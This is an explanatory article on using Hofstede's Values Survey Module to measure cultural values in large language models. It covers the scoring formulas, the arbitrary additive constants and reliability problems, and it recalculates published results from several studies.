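# Applying Hofstede's Values Survey Module to large language models, and what the scores mean

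## What does Hofstede's questionnaire measure, and how is it scored?

The Values Survey Module (VSM) is a short questionnaire for comparing the values of countries. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede (1928–2020) developed it from his research on national culture. Its current version, the VSM 2013, has 24 questions about work, private life and general outlook. A researcher gives it to similar groups of people in two or more countries, averages each group's answers to each question, and combines the averages into six scores, one for each of Hofstede's "dimensions" of culture. Since 2023 researchers have also given it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and have interpreted the results as a model's cultural values or as how close those values are to a particular country's.

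The dimensions began as a by-product of personnel research at IBM, which Hofstede joined in 1965. Between 1967 and 1973 the company surveyed its employees in more than 70 countries, collecting over 100,000 questionnaires about topics such as salary, job security and relations with bosses. Hofstede found the clearest patterns when he averaged the answers by country. Secretaries and engineers answered differently, but ranking the countries by either group's answers gave the same order. He then looked for groups of questions whose country averages rose and fell together, and each group became a dimension. His 1980 book *Culture's Consequences* described four of them across 40 countries. A fifth, long-term orientation, came from his work with the psychologist Michael Harris Bond on a survey of Chinese values. Michael Minkov found the sixth, indulgence, in the World Values Survey, an international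 series of opinion polls, and Hofstede added it to his model in 2010.

In *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* (2013), Hofstede recalled that colleagues and students wanted the questionnaire before the book came out, and that he sent it to them "hesitatingly". Revised versions followed in 1982, 1994, 2008 and 2013. The questions changed a good deal between versions, which matters for the dispute over reliability discussed below.

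### The items and the six formulas

Respondents to Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) first rate how important ten features of an ideal job would be to them, such as to "have sufficient time for your personal or home life". They also rate the importance of four things in private life, including "moderation: having few desires". The remaining items cover health, nervousness, happiness, national pride and opinions about organisations. Each of these items has five numbered answers. Six further questions record the respondent's sex, age, schooling, occupation, current nationality and nationality at birth.

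Each dimension score uses four of the 24 items. *Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) reproduces the formulas below from Hofstede and Minkov's *Values Survey Module 2013 Manual*. In these formulas, m07 is a group's mean answer to item 7, and C is a constant that the researcher chooses separately for each dimension.

| Dimension | In a high-scoring society | Dimension score |
|---|---|---|
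| Power distance (PDI) | people with little power expect and accept its unequal distribution | 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C |
| Individualism (IDV) | ties are loose, and people look after themselves and their immediate family | 35(m04 − m01) + 35(m09 − m06) + C |
| Masculinity (MAS) | gender roles differ sharply, and men are meant to be tough and ambitious | 35(m05 − m03) + 35(m08 − m10) + C |
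| Uncertainty avoidance (UAI) | people feel threatened by ambiguous or unknown situations | 40(m18 − m15) + 25(m21 − m24) + C |
| Long-term orientation (LTO) | thrift, perseverance and adaptation count for more than tradition and social obligation | 40(m13 − m14) + 25(m19 − m22) + C |
| Indulgence (IVR) | people freely follow their desires for leisure, fun and spending | 35(m12 − m11) + 40(m17 − m16) + C |

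On the importance items, 1 means "of utmost importance" and 5 means hardly any importance, so a low mean indicates a strong preference and the subtractions can look backwards. For example, the power distance score rises when a group cares little about being consulted by the boss (a high m07) and a lot about having a boss it can respect (a low m02). It also rises when people report that subordinates are often afraid to contradict their boss (a high m20) and when they agree that nobody should have two bosses (a low m23).

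The items are often much narrower than the dimension they stand for. The masculinity score weighs recognition and promotion against pleasant colleagues and a desirable place to live, and none of its four items mentions men or women. The Culture Factor, a company that publishes country scores commercially, has since renamed the dimension "Motivation towards Achievement and Success" without changing its scores.

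*Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (2025) and *CulFiT* (2025) both give the second weight in the masculinity formula as 25. The correct weight is 35, as in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024), so the formula is worth checking before copying it from a paper on language models. The error changes the score by ten times the difference between m08 and m10, which is 10 points for a group whose means on those two items differ by 1. The calculations may still have used the correct weight, since the error could be only a misprint in the appendix.

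### The additive constant

Suppose group A has means of 2.4 on item 7, 1.9 on item 2, 2.9 on item 20 and 3.1 on item 23. Its power distance score is

35(2.4 − 1.9) + 25(2.9 − 3.1) + C = 17.5 − 5 + C = 12.5 + C.

Group B has means of 3.0, 1.7, 3.3 and 2.8 on the same items, which gives

35(3.0 − 1.7) + 25(3.3 − 2.8) + C = 45.5 + 12.5 + C = 58 + C.

Group B scores 45.5 points higher than group A for any value of the constant C, so C has no effect on comparisons within a study. According to the manual, C is included so that researchers can shift their scores into the range from 0 to 100.

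The constant C has a large effect on comparisons with anything outside the study. Hofstede's published power distance score for the United States is 40. Group A matches that score if the researcher sets C at 27.5, and group B matches it if C is −18. Nothing in the questionnaire answers favours either value. As Asseri and Asseri point out, nobody has reported the constants behind the published country scores, so the distance between a new score and a published one is undefined. A distance computed over all six dimensions contains six such arbitrary constants. Their solution is to compare only profiles measured on the same scale, so that the constants cancel.

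Hofstede and Minkov describe another solution, which they call anchoring. A researcher who wants to add a country to the existing set also surveys a country already in it, then shifts all the new scores by the difference between that country's old and new scores. If group A were American, the shift would be 27.5 points and group B's score would become 85.5. But this only works if the new samples resemble the old ones in everything except nationality.

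Some of the published scores come from the IBM surveys, others from later extensions, and a few from informed estimates. Not all of them fall within the usual 0–100 scale. The *Dimension data matrix*, the download page on Hofstede's website, lists original values of 112 for Greece on uncertainty avoidance and 110 for Slovakia on masculinity. According to The Culture Factor's *Frequently asked questions*, the company revised the individualism and long-term orientation scores in October 2023, and the American individualism score fell considerably. Two studies that compare their results with "Hofstede's scores" may therefore be using different numbers.

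### Why the scores need groups

The weights of 25 to 40 scale small differences between means up to a convenient size, but they also magnify noise. If one person in a group of 50 moves one step on item 7, the group's mean moves by 0.02 and its power distance score by 0.7 points. In a group of 20, the score moves by 1.75 points. With a single respondent, it moves by 35 points, and a one-step change on the most heavily weighted items moves their score by 40.

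In the manual's worked example, 54 answers about job security have a standard deviation of 0.94 steps. If we roughly assume a standard deviation of one step for each of the four power distance items, and that the items vary independently, a score computed from one person has a standard deviation of √(35² + 35² + 25² + 25²), or about 61 points. For the average of 20 people the figure is about 14, and for 50 people about 9. Country scores normally span about 100 points on this index, while one person's answers can produce anything from −240 to +240 before the constant is added.

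In their conditions of use, Hofstede and Minkov call 50 respondents per country ideal for a homogeneous sample and rule out samples below 20, where a few outlying answers would distort the result. If a sample mixes different groups, these numbers apply to each group. They also require matched samples, because answers vary with gender, age, education, occupation and the date of the survey as well as with nationality. Finally, they rule out scoring individuals, a point that Hofstede's son Gert Jan Hofstede was still begging readers to pass on in *VSM 2013 now also in Slovenian* (2018). This raises the question of whether the questionnaire can be used to score a single language model.

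The manual gives ten countries as the minimum for testing the questionnaire's reliability, because the test treats each country as one data point. Two matched groups are enough for a comparison, but according to the manual, users with so few countries have to take the reliability for granted.

Hofstede and Minkov warn in particular against comparing new scores with published ones. Samples must be matched on date, among other things, and the IBM surveys date from around 1970, so they consider a proper match virtually impossible today. Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa gave the 1994 version to 329 students from seven Arab societies at the University of Sharjah, and expressed surprise that the average scores differed from those of IBM's Arab employees some four decades earlier. Hofstede replied that the two groups were not comparable and that matching scores would have been surprising. He did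 accept the comparison among the seven student groups as "more or less valid". He wrote that new studies usually reproduce the differences between countries, even though they cannot reproduce the scores.

The official *VSM 2013* page offers more than twenty translations of the questionnaire, but volunteers supplied them and the site's editors post them "without quality control".

### How the questionnaire performs on people

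Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, tested Hofstede's claim about differences for individualism, power distance and indulgence, three of the six dimensions. They used VSM 2013 responses from 22,863 people in 57 countries to check whether the four items for each dimension form a coherent scale, and whether the resulting country scores resemble Hofstede's.

To check internal consistency, they used a standard measure, Cronbach's alpha. With four standardised items, alpha equals 4r / (1 + 3r), where r is the average correlation between pairs of items after reversing any that point the other way. Alpha is 1 if the items are perfectly correlated, 0 if the average correlation is zero, and negative if the average correlation is negative. Researchers conventionally require an alpha of at least 0.70, which with four items means an average correlation of about 0.37. Since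 the VSM describes countries, these are correlations across country means.

| Scale | Alpha, all respondents | Alpha, female students aged 18–28 | Correlation with Hofstede's country scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.34 | 0.17 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

These results are very poor. An alpha of −0.71 means that the power distance items, which should rise and fall together, have an average correlation of about −0.12. The correlations with Hofstede's scores are weak, and all their intervals include zero. The additive constant can't explain this, because adding the same number to every country's score leaves a correlation unchanged.

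The dispute predates the current version. *An international study of the psychometric properties of the Hofstede values survey* (Spector, Cooper and Sparks, 2001) examined the 1994 version in samples from 23 nations and provinces. When the data were aggregated by sample, alphas were poor for every dimension except long-term orientation. According to Gerlach and Eriksson's summary, Hofstede replied the following year that the country scores were demonstrably valid, so the scales must be reliable, and that badly matched samples might explain the poor alphas. Spector and Cooper then controlled for their samples' demographics and found no improvement.

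Hofstede is right that a measure that consistently predicts what it should cannot be mostly noise. But the evidence for validity came largely from the original IBM scores, and the questions have changed since. Only one of the four current power distance items, the one about having two bosses, resembles an item from the original survey. It is also the item that correlated best with Hofstede's scores, at 0.54. The old scores may well be valid, but that is weak evidence for the validity of a questionnaire made mostly of new items.

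The objection about samples is stronger. About 79% of Gerlach and Eriksson's respondents were students and the average age was 25, while many of the items concern bosses, promotion and job security. Gerlach and Eriksson acknowledge that these respondents may have had little experience of work. Half a century of cultural change could also have weakened the link with the IBM data. But the subsample of young female students was fairly closely matched, and its alphas were still far too low. The full samples also reproduced national differences in another trait, autonomy values, with a correlation of 0.65 with the World Values Survey across 46 countries. These results make it hard to attribute the failure entirely to the use of students. The untested dimensions don't look much safer. Gerlach and Eriksson cite a separate study of 47 countries that failed to replicate masculinity and uncertainty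 avoidance, and one of its two authors was Minkov, who co-wrote the VSM 2013 manual.

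## What did Cao et al. and Masoud et al. find, and do their numbers support it?

Researchers began putting Hofstede's questions to language models shortly before ChatGPT appeared. In *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022) tested three multilingual models (mBERT, XLM and XLM-R). These models predict missing words and cannot hold a conversation, so the researchers turned each item into a sentence with a gap. For the item about time for personal or home life, the score was the difference between the log probabilities of "important" and "unimportant" filling the gap. They did this in 13 languages, each standing for one country, and put the scores through the VSM formulas.

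On each dimension, Arora and colleagues compared the models' ordering of the 13 countries with Hofstede's. The 18 correlations (three models, six dimensions) ranged from −0.44 to 0.38, and none was statistically significant. The models also disagreed with each other. On masculinity, the correlation between XLM and mBERT was −0.41. Arora and colleagues also correlated the six dimension scores within each country, with results ranging from 0.99 for Pakistan with one model to −0.83 for Turkey with another. Each dimension has its own additive constant, which can change the ranking of dimensions within a country but not the ranking of countries on one dimension.

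### ChatGPT and five countries

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, gave ChatGPT the VSM 2013 and ranked dimensions within countries. They asked how important each thing was "for an average American", and likewise for China, Germany, Japan and Spain, rather than asking for ChatGPT's own preferences. They asked about all five countries in English, and about the last four in the local language as well. As a check, they tried a second English wording that referred to a country's "culture setting" instead of its average person.

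When ChatGPT named two neighbouring options, they scored the answer halfway between them. For example, when asked about being consulted by the boss, it named both "very important" and "of moderate importance" as likely American answers, which they scored as 2.5. The American power distance score of 17.5 comes entirely from that half point.

They set all six constants to zero and compared each country's scores with Hofstede's using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly reversed ones.

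| Prompt | US | China | Germany | Japan | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, average person | 0.70 | −0.77 | −0.66 | −0.06 | 0.26 |
| Local language, average person | – | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| English, "culture setting" | 0.41 | 0.32 | −0.14 | 0.12 | −0.06 |

Cao and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was closest to American culture, and that English prompts reduced the differences between cultures and biased the answers towards American ones. None of the correlations in the table is statistically significant. The American correlation has a p-value of 0.12, meaning that unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this strong about 12% of the time. Cao and colleagues acknowledged that the survey might have been in ChatGPT's training data, and that a language is an imperfect stand-in for a culture.

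In a separate test, Cao and colleagues argued with ChatGPT about how important interesting work is to the average Chinese person. Its initial answer was 1.5, between "of utmost importance" and "very important". It gave 2.5 after they disagreed, 3.5 after they mentioned a Chinese friend who thought interesting work unimportant, and 1.0 after they insisted that everybody thought it vital. They concluded that ChatGPT keeps its own view when given irrelevant information, which is how they classed the friend's opinion. But after they mentioned the friend, its answer was 3.5, two points from its initial 1.5.

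### Recalculating the American result

The figure of 0.70 is easy to reproduce from the published scores.

| Dimension | ChatGPT's score | Rank | Hofstede's score | Rank | Squared difference in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 17.5 | 4 | 40 | 5 | 1 |
| Individualism | 35 | 2.5 | 91 | 1 | 2.25 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 35 | 2.5 | 46 | 4 | 2.25 |
| Masculinity | −40 | 5 | 62 | 3 | 4 |
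| Long-term orientation | −60 | 6 | 26 | 6 | 0 |
| Indulgence | 75 | 1 | 68 | 2 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 10.5, so Spearman's formula gives 1 − 6 × 10.5 / (6 × 35) = 0.70. If the researchers had chosen a constant of 100 for power distance and left the others at zero, ChatGPT's power distance score would be 117.5, the highest of the six, and the correlation would fall to about 0.23. If they chose all six constants freely, the correlation could be anything from −1 to 1. The scales have unrelated zero points, so it makes no sense to ask, for example, whether Americans are more indulgent than individualist.

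Two rows of the published scores also seem to have swapped labels. ChatGPT's answers come in whole and half steps, and both weights in the masculinity formula are 35, so a masculinity score with a constant of zero must be a multiple of 17.5. Every score in the row labelled uncertainty avoidance is a multiple of 17.5, but the row labelled masculinity contains scores that aren't, such as −40 and −7.5. Swapping the labels raises the American correlation to 0.84, so the apparent mistake weakened the evidence for the main finding.

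We can test that finding without the constants by subtracting the five-country average on each dimension from each country's score, both in ChatGPT's answers and in Hofstede's data. The constants cancel, leaving how far each country is above or below the average. The table below gives the correlations with the two labels corrected. Its local-language row uses the American answers from the first English prompt.

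| Prompt | US | China | Germany | Japan | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, average person | 0.89 | −0.54 | −0.60 | 0.26 | −0.66 |
| Local language, average person | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.09 | −0.20 |
| English, "culture setting" | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The American result holds and gets stronger with the first English wording, "for an average American", but the United States comes last of the five countries with the second, which refers to American culture instead. I would not rely much on a finding that reverses with that change in wording, especially with only six data points per country.

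The same problem affects the finding about language. For the four other countries, switching from the first English wording to the local language raises the average correlation from −0.39 to 0.39, but switching to the second English wording raises it by just as much.

The evidence for flattening is mostly two example items, on which ChatGPT answered 1 in English and 3 in Japanese or Chinese. Across the four countries, the range of scores in English is identical to the range in the local languages on three dimensions, narrower on two and wider on one. The evidence for an American bias is a little better. With the first wording, the four countries' scores are on average 32 points from the American ones in English and 49 in the local languages. But measured against the American answers to the second wording, the averages are 43 and 39.

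### The Cultural Alignment Test

Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, avoided the constants by ranking countries. Their Cultural Alignment Test asks a model the 24 items five times with different random seeds, averages the answers and calculates the six dimension scores. It then ranks the United States, China and the Arab countries on each dimension and compares the rankings with Hofstede's.

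Masoud et al. ran two main comparisons. To test default answers, they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the questionnaire in English, Chinese and Arabic without naming a country, and used each language to represent one of the three regions. To test country personas, they told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, in English to act like a person from one of the regions. They also varied GPT-3.5's sampling settings, which control how random its output is, and compared Llama 2 with a version fine-tuned on Chinese conversations. Repeating the questionnaire with five random seeds added little information, because Llama 2 gave identical answers every time and the GPT models usually did too.

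Their measure of agreement is Kendall's tau. With no ties, it is the number of pairs of regions in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Three regions make only three pairs, so tau can only be 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1, and a random order matches perfectly one time in six. Averaging over six dimensions reduces the effect of chance, but if the dimensions are independent, the average for a model answering at random would still have a standard deviation of about 0.26.

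If a model gives all three regions the same score, tau is undefined. In an earlier version of the study, *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models*, Masoud, Liu and colleagues (2023) set tau to −1 in such cases, the value for a perfectly reversed order. The 2025 results seem to follow the same rule, since GPT-3.5's personas have identical masculinity scores and the table gives a tau of −1.00.

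The earlier preprint covered the United States, Saudi Arabia, China and Slovakia, and tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard with 30 runs each. GPT-4's personas had the highest average tau, 0.33, and made the fewest mistakes on the United States, which they misplaced on two of the six dimensions. In the 2025 version, GPT-4 had an average tau of 0.11 in both comparisons, and its personas misplaced the United States on all six dimensions but China on only two.

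Masoud and colleagues suggested that developers do less safety testing in Chinese, which might make a model more responsive to questions in that language. That could hardly explain the result, because all the persona prompts were in English.

### An apparent error in the rankings

The published coefficients don't follow from the published answers. For individualism, the paper gives the correct order as United States, Arab countries, China. With a constant of zero, GPT-4's persona answers produce scores of 91, 0 and −28 for those regions. This order is correct, so tau should be 1, but the table gives 0.33. The correct order also means that GPT-4 can't have misplaced the United States on every dimension.

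The published tau of 0.33 probably comes from a common programming mistake, which is to treat positions in a list as ranks. Hofstede's individualism scores for the United States, China and the Arab countries are 91, 20 and 38. Sorted from lowest to highest, the order is China, the Arab countries, the United States, or 2, 3, 1 by their positions in the original list. The countries' ranks are 3, 1, 2. If a program uses the positions as ranks and compares them with GPT-4's ranks from the highest score down (1, 3, 2), tau is 0.33.

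Applying this slip throughout, with undefined values set to −1, reproduces all 29 coefficients in the main results table. It also reproduces GPT-4's published error rates of 100% for the United States, 33% for China and 100% for the Arab countries. Only the original code could confirm this explanation, but so many matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

The recalculated averages below use ordinary ranks. Hofstede's scores, in the same order as the formulas table above, are 80, 20, 66, 30, 87 and 24 for China, and 80, 38, 53, 68, 23 and 34 for the Arab countries.

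| Model | Default answers, published | Default answers, recalculated | Personas, published | Personas, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | −0.06 | 0.41 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2 | – | – | −0.73 | 0.33 |

The recalculated persona averages leave out dimensions with undefined or missing scores, one for GPT-3.5 and two for Llama 2. GPT-4's average for default answers is unchanged, but only by chance, since most of the coefficients in it are different.

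These figures suggest that GPT-4 could reproduce Hofstede's broad contrasts when told which country to represent, but not when only the prompt language changed. With personas, it put the three regions in nearly the right order, with an average about three standard deviations above chance, and misplaced the United States only on uncertainty avoidance. Its default answers in the three languages were barely better than chance. The published conclusion was instead that all the models struggled with cultural values and that GPT-4 did especially badly on the United States. This is still a weak test, because it uses only three regions and GPT-4's training data may have included Hofstede's findings.

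The conclusion about sampling settings is also in doubt. Masoud and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's personas did worst at the default settings, with an average of −0.39, and best at one of the eight alternatives, with 0.39. With ordinary ranks, the default settings average higher than that alternative, at 0.53 compared with 0.36.

The paper also prints 25 instead of 35 as the second weight in the masculinity formula, but either weight puts the regions in the same order in all the main comparisons.

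The comparison between the two versions of Llama 2 is hard to interpret. The published averages are −0.73 for the English-tuned model and −0.19 for the Chinese-tuned one. According to the text, the Chinese-tuned model answered "very proud" to the question about national pride for all three regions, but the table of answers has a 0 for two of them, which isn't an option on the 1-to-5 scale.

### Using the questionnaire as a benchmark

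Other researchers have since used Hofstede's scores as a target for models they train. *CulFiT*, which trains models on multilingual critiques of their mistakes, includes an evaluation based on his dimensions. In *CulturePark*, Li, Teney and colleagues (2024) generated conversations between simulated people from different cultures and used them to fine-tune versions of GPT-3.5 for particular cultures. They then gave these models the VSM 2013 and measured alignment by the Euclidean distance between the models' six scores and Hofstede's. The fine-tuned models scored much closer to Hofstede's values than either the original GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

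Before measuring the distances, they "selected proper C" to anchor the answers to Hofstede's data. As with groups A and B in the earlier example, the choice of constant can determine which model comes out closer. Using the same constant for both models is fairer than fitting one to each, but it doesn't solve this problem.

Li and colleagues applied the same measure to people. Twenty-four participants learned about one of six cultures by talking either to a fine-tuned model or to GPT-4, then took the VSM 2013 as an exam on that culture. The average distance from Hofstede's scores was 176 for those who used the fine-tuned models and 216 for those who used GPT-4. The fine-tuned group was closer for all six cultures, which would be unusual by chance. But only two people studied each culture with each kind of model, and the differences ranged from 20 to 52 points, about as much as one person's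 score can move when one answer changes by one step.

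## How far do the scores change with language, persona and answer format?

A model's VSM answers can change with the prompt language, the country persona and the form of the question, such as the order of the options. These effects are hard to separate in the early studies. Cao and colleagues named a country in every prompt, so their results don't show the effect of changing the language alone. Masoud and colleagues tested prompts in different languages without personas and prompts in English with personas, but never a persona in its own country's language.

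### Prompt language and country personas

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025) compared all three arrangements. They asked ten models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, the 24 VSM items and 39 questions from the World Values Survey. They paired each of 11 countries or regions with one language and ran every prompt 12 times, which produced 332,640 answers.

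Two conditions used prompts in the local language, one asking for the perspective of "a human" and the other for that of a person from the country. A third used the same country persona in English. Prompts with no perspective were also tested, but those answers were left out of the main analysis because the models alternated between answering as people and answering as software. GPT-4 sometimes rated leisure time as very important and sometimes rated it as not at all important, explaining that an AI doesn't need any. Default answers may therefore mix two kinds of response.

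For each VSM dimension, the table gives the correlation between a model's scores and Hofstede's across the 11 countries, averaged over the ten models. The additive constants don't affect these correlations.

| Dimension | Local language, no country named | Local language, country persona | English, country persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Indulgence | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
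| Power distance | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.62 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| Masculinity | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| All six | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

Averaged over the six dimensions, all ten models did best with a persona in English and worst with the local language alone. For comparison, a single correlation over 11 countries has to reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant. The average correlation exceeds that level on three dimensions with English personas and on none with the local language alone.

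Changing only the language changed the answers, and on the VSM items it changed them more than English personas did. The standard deviation between countries averaged 21% of the mean answer when only the language varied, and 15% when only the persona did. But most of the variation between languages had little to do with the differences Hofstede recorded between countries. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn suggest that models store comparative knowledge about cultures mainly in English.

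Translation may also be part of the explanation. In Turkish, the average long-term orientation score was −0.21 on a scale centred on zero, while the averages for the other ten languages were between −0.05 and 0.10. With an English persona, Turkey scored −0.06 and was no longer an outlier. Hofstede's score for Turkey is near the middle of the 11, so the Turkish wording is a more likely cause than Turkish culture. Native speakers had edited the prompts, and two language models had checked that the answer scales ran in the same direction, but an item could still mean different things in different languages.

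On the World Values Survey questions, the three conditions ranked in the same order with smaller gaps (0.23, 0.38 and 0.44). When the researchers instead compared each country's whole pattern of answers on that survey, personas in the local language and in English did about equally well (0.57 and 0.55). Adding the local language to a persona therefore made little difference on this survey but clearly worsened the results on the other.

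This conflicts with Cao and colleagues' finding that ChatGPT's personas matched Hofstede's scores better in the local language. Their comparison covered one model and four countries, much less data than the newer result is based on. A second English wording also improved the match as much as using the local language did.

### Distance from a country

All ten models also leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. This finding comes from 23 World Values Survey questions rather than the VSM, whose unknown constants rule out comparisons across dimensions. English prompts for an Indian persona, for example, produced answers that correlated at 0.72 with those of American respondents and at 0.20 with those of Indian respondents. Japanese respondents answered these questions much as German, American and Dutch respondents did, which helps explain Japan's place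 in the group.

Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, used the VSM to measure how closely models match countries. They tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 in English and Chinese, each with an American persona, a Chinese persona or none. To get more answers from the models, they reworded the items to ask about "the average person". They collected 20 completed questionnaires per condition, the manual's minimum for a group of people, and set the temperature to 2 to make the answers vary.

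Their measure is the sum of the absolute differences between a model's six scores and a country's. They called a total of up to 90 a strong alignment and one of up to 120 a soft alignment. Dividing a model's published total by six gives its average difference per score.

| Prompt | Average distance to the US | Average distance to China |
|---|---|---|
| English, no persona | 109.1 | 225.0 |
| Chinese, no persona | 144.6 | 190.9 |
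| English, persona from that country | 113.7 | 158.0 |
| Chinese, persona from that country | 142.5 | 176.5 |

For China, the conditions rank in the same order as in the previous study. Prompting in Chinese alone improved the match somewhat, a Chinese persona in Chinese improved it more, and a Chinese persona in English improved it most. For the United States, adding a persona in English made the match slightly worse, mainly because most of the models were already close.

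In English without a persona, four of the six models were strongly aligned with the United States: GPT-4o at a distance of 86.5, GPT-5 at 76.75, and DeepSeek's V3.1 and V3 at 76.25 and 68.5. The two DeepSeek models stayed closer to the United States than to China in all six conditions, although a Chinese company made them. Without a persona, GPT-4 was closer to China (127.75) than to the United States (191.75), but an American persona roughly reversed the two figures. GPT-4.1 was the only model to align strongly with China, at 89.25, and only when asked in Chinese without a persona.

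These labels depend on the additive constants. Luther and Brown chose each constant so that the scores from all models and conditions ran from 0 to 100 or, if the range was wider or narrower, so that its midpoint was 50. Consider a model that falls exactly in the middle of the range on every dimension and so scores 50 on all six. Using the older Hofstede scores, its distance from the United States is

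|50 − 40| + |50 − 91| + |50 − 62| + |50 − 46| + |50 − 26| + |50 − 68| = 109,

and its distance from China is 159. It would count as softly aligned with the United States only because American scores happen to lie closer to 50. The six models' average distance from the United States in English was also 109. Their average distance from China was 225, well above 159, so the choice of midpoint doesn't account for the whole American lean.

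The thresholds are fairly arbitrary. GPT-4.1 qualified as strongly aligned with China by 0.75 points, and changing one constant by one point could have disqualified it. Because the constants depend on the range of the models' scores, adding a seventh model with extreme scores would have changed the distances of the other six.

### Measuring a national difference without the constants

Asseri and Asseri avoided this problem by comparing a model's personas with each other. They tested JEV, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, well after the other models discussed here. JEV takes a question with fixed options and returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The researchers used these probabilities to calculate an expected answer.

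They described 12 Saudi and 12 American respondents, matched on age and gender, and also asked the items with no respondent described. They used English and Arabic, phrased the requests in eight ways and repeated each prompt 30 times, for a total of 288,000 answers. Repeating the prompts added almost nothing because the expected answers barely changed between calls.

Their method starts by subtracting the American personas' six scores from the Saudi personas' scores, which removes the constants. Subtracting Hofstede's American scores from his Saudi scores gives a second set of six differences to compare with the first. If d is JEV's set and h is Hofstede's, the two main measures are

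share = (d · h) / |h|² and discrepancy = |d − h| / |h|.

The share measures how far JEV's difference extends in the direction of Hofstede's, with 100% meaning exactly as far. The discrepancy also counts movement in other directions. It is 0% for a perfect copy of Hofstede's difference and 100% for a model whose Saudi and American personas answer identically. The two measures can differ, as the English results from the main set-up show.

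| Dimension | Hofstede's Saudi−US difference | JEV's difference | Product | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +55 | +36.8 | 2,024 | 331 |
| Individualism | −66 | −73.6 | 4,858 | 58 |
| Masculinity | −2 | +9.6 | −19 | 135 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +34 | +15.5 | 527 | 342 |
| Long-term orientation | +10 | −33.0 | −330 | 1,849 |
| Indulgence | −16 | −43.2 | 691 | 740 |
| Total | | | 7,751 | 3,455 |

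The squares of Hofstede's differences add up to 8,897, so the share is 7,751 / 8,897, or 87%. The discrepancy is √3,455 / √8,897, or 62%. Individualism alone accounts for nearly two thirds of the product total, so the high share mostly means that JEV got the largest national difference right. More than half of the squared error comes from long-term orientation, where JEV's difference has the wrong sign. JEV's Saudi personas expressed more national pride and cared more about doing a service to a friend, and the VSM formula counts both as short-term orientation.

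The benchmark is also uncertain. If Saudi scores from a 2021 study by Almutairi, Heller and Yen replace Hofstede's, the share rises to 104% and the discrepancy to 69%. The two countries then differ by only one point on long-term orientation, and the indulgence gap is −54, so JEV's figure of −43 no longer looks exaggerated.

The share fell to 62% in Arabic, while the discrepancy stayed at 60%. To find out why, Asseri and Asseri mixed the languages, using a type of persona prompt common for chat models.

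| | English items | Arabic items |
|---|---|---|
| English persona text | 103.5% | 71.6% |
| Arabic persona text | 97.2% | 70.2% |

Switching the items to Arabic lowered the share by about 30 points on average, and switching the persona text lowered it by about 4. In Arabic, the statement about avoiding two bosses and the one about never breaking an organisation's rules lost nearly all of their national contrast. Because the experiment used only one Arabic translation, it can't separate the effect of Arabic from the effect of that translation's wording. But it does show that "prompt language" in these studies includes the translation of the questionnaire.

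Changing the language was also a poor substitute for adding a persona. When the prompt described no respondent, switching from English to Arabic moved JEV in the Saudi direction on only one of six dimensions in the main set-up, and on three or four in the others. Random changes would move three dimensions in that direction on average.

Persona details other than nationality also affect the scores. JEV's older personas scored far lower than its young ones on individualism and masculinity. Among the Saudi personas the gaps were 58 and 88 points, and the masculinity gap was larger than any difference between the two nationalities. Adding a gender and an age group to personas that had only a country weakened the national difference. The share fell from 96% to 85% in English and from 81% to 57% in Arabic. Two studies that both use "Saudi personas" may therefore get different results because only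 one gives its personas an age.

### Option order and free answers

Older models separated nationalities much less clearly. In *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs*, Zhong, Yun and Sun tested six open models from the Llama 2, Qwen and Mixtral families with 54 personas, which combined nine nationalities, three ages and two genders. The spread of scores between nationalities was only 15% to 67% of the spread between the real countries.

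They also compared the effects of language and option order. When they shuffled the options, keeping each number attached to its text, the models' average answers to the 24 items correlated with the original ones at 0.72 to 0.94. The correlations between English and Chinese answers were lower for every model, ranging from 0.32 to 0.84. The dimension scores can still change a lot when the answers correlate highly, because the formulas multiply small differences. Shuffling reduced Qwen-14B's average individualism score from 83 to 7, whereas switching to Chinese reduced it only to 72.

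Zhong and colleagues concluded that a model's size affects its cultural values more than its family does, and linked this to how well the model generates text. In English, the individualism scores of the three Llama 2 models rise with size, from 20 to 45 to 67. With the answer options shuffled, the scores are 8, 29 and 28, so the two larger models differ by only 1 point. Part of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from how the models respond to the order of the options. The researchers also entered the neutral answer, 3, for the two health-related items and for any reply they could not interpret, which makes small differences in the scores harder to attribute to values.

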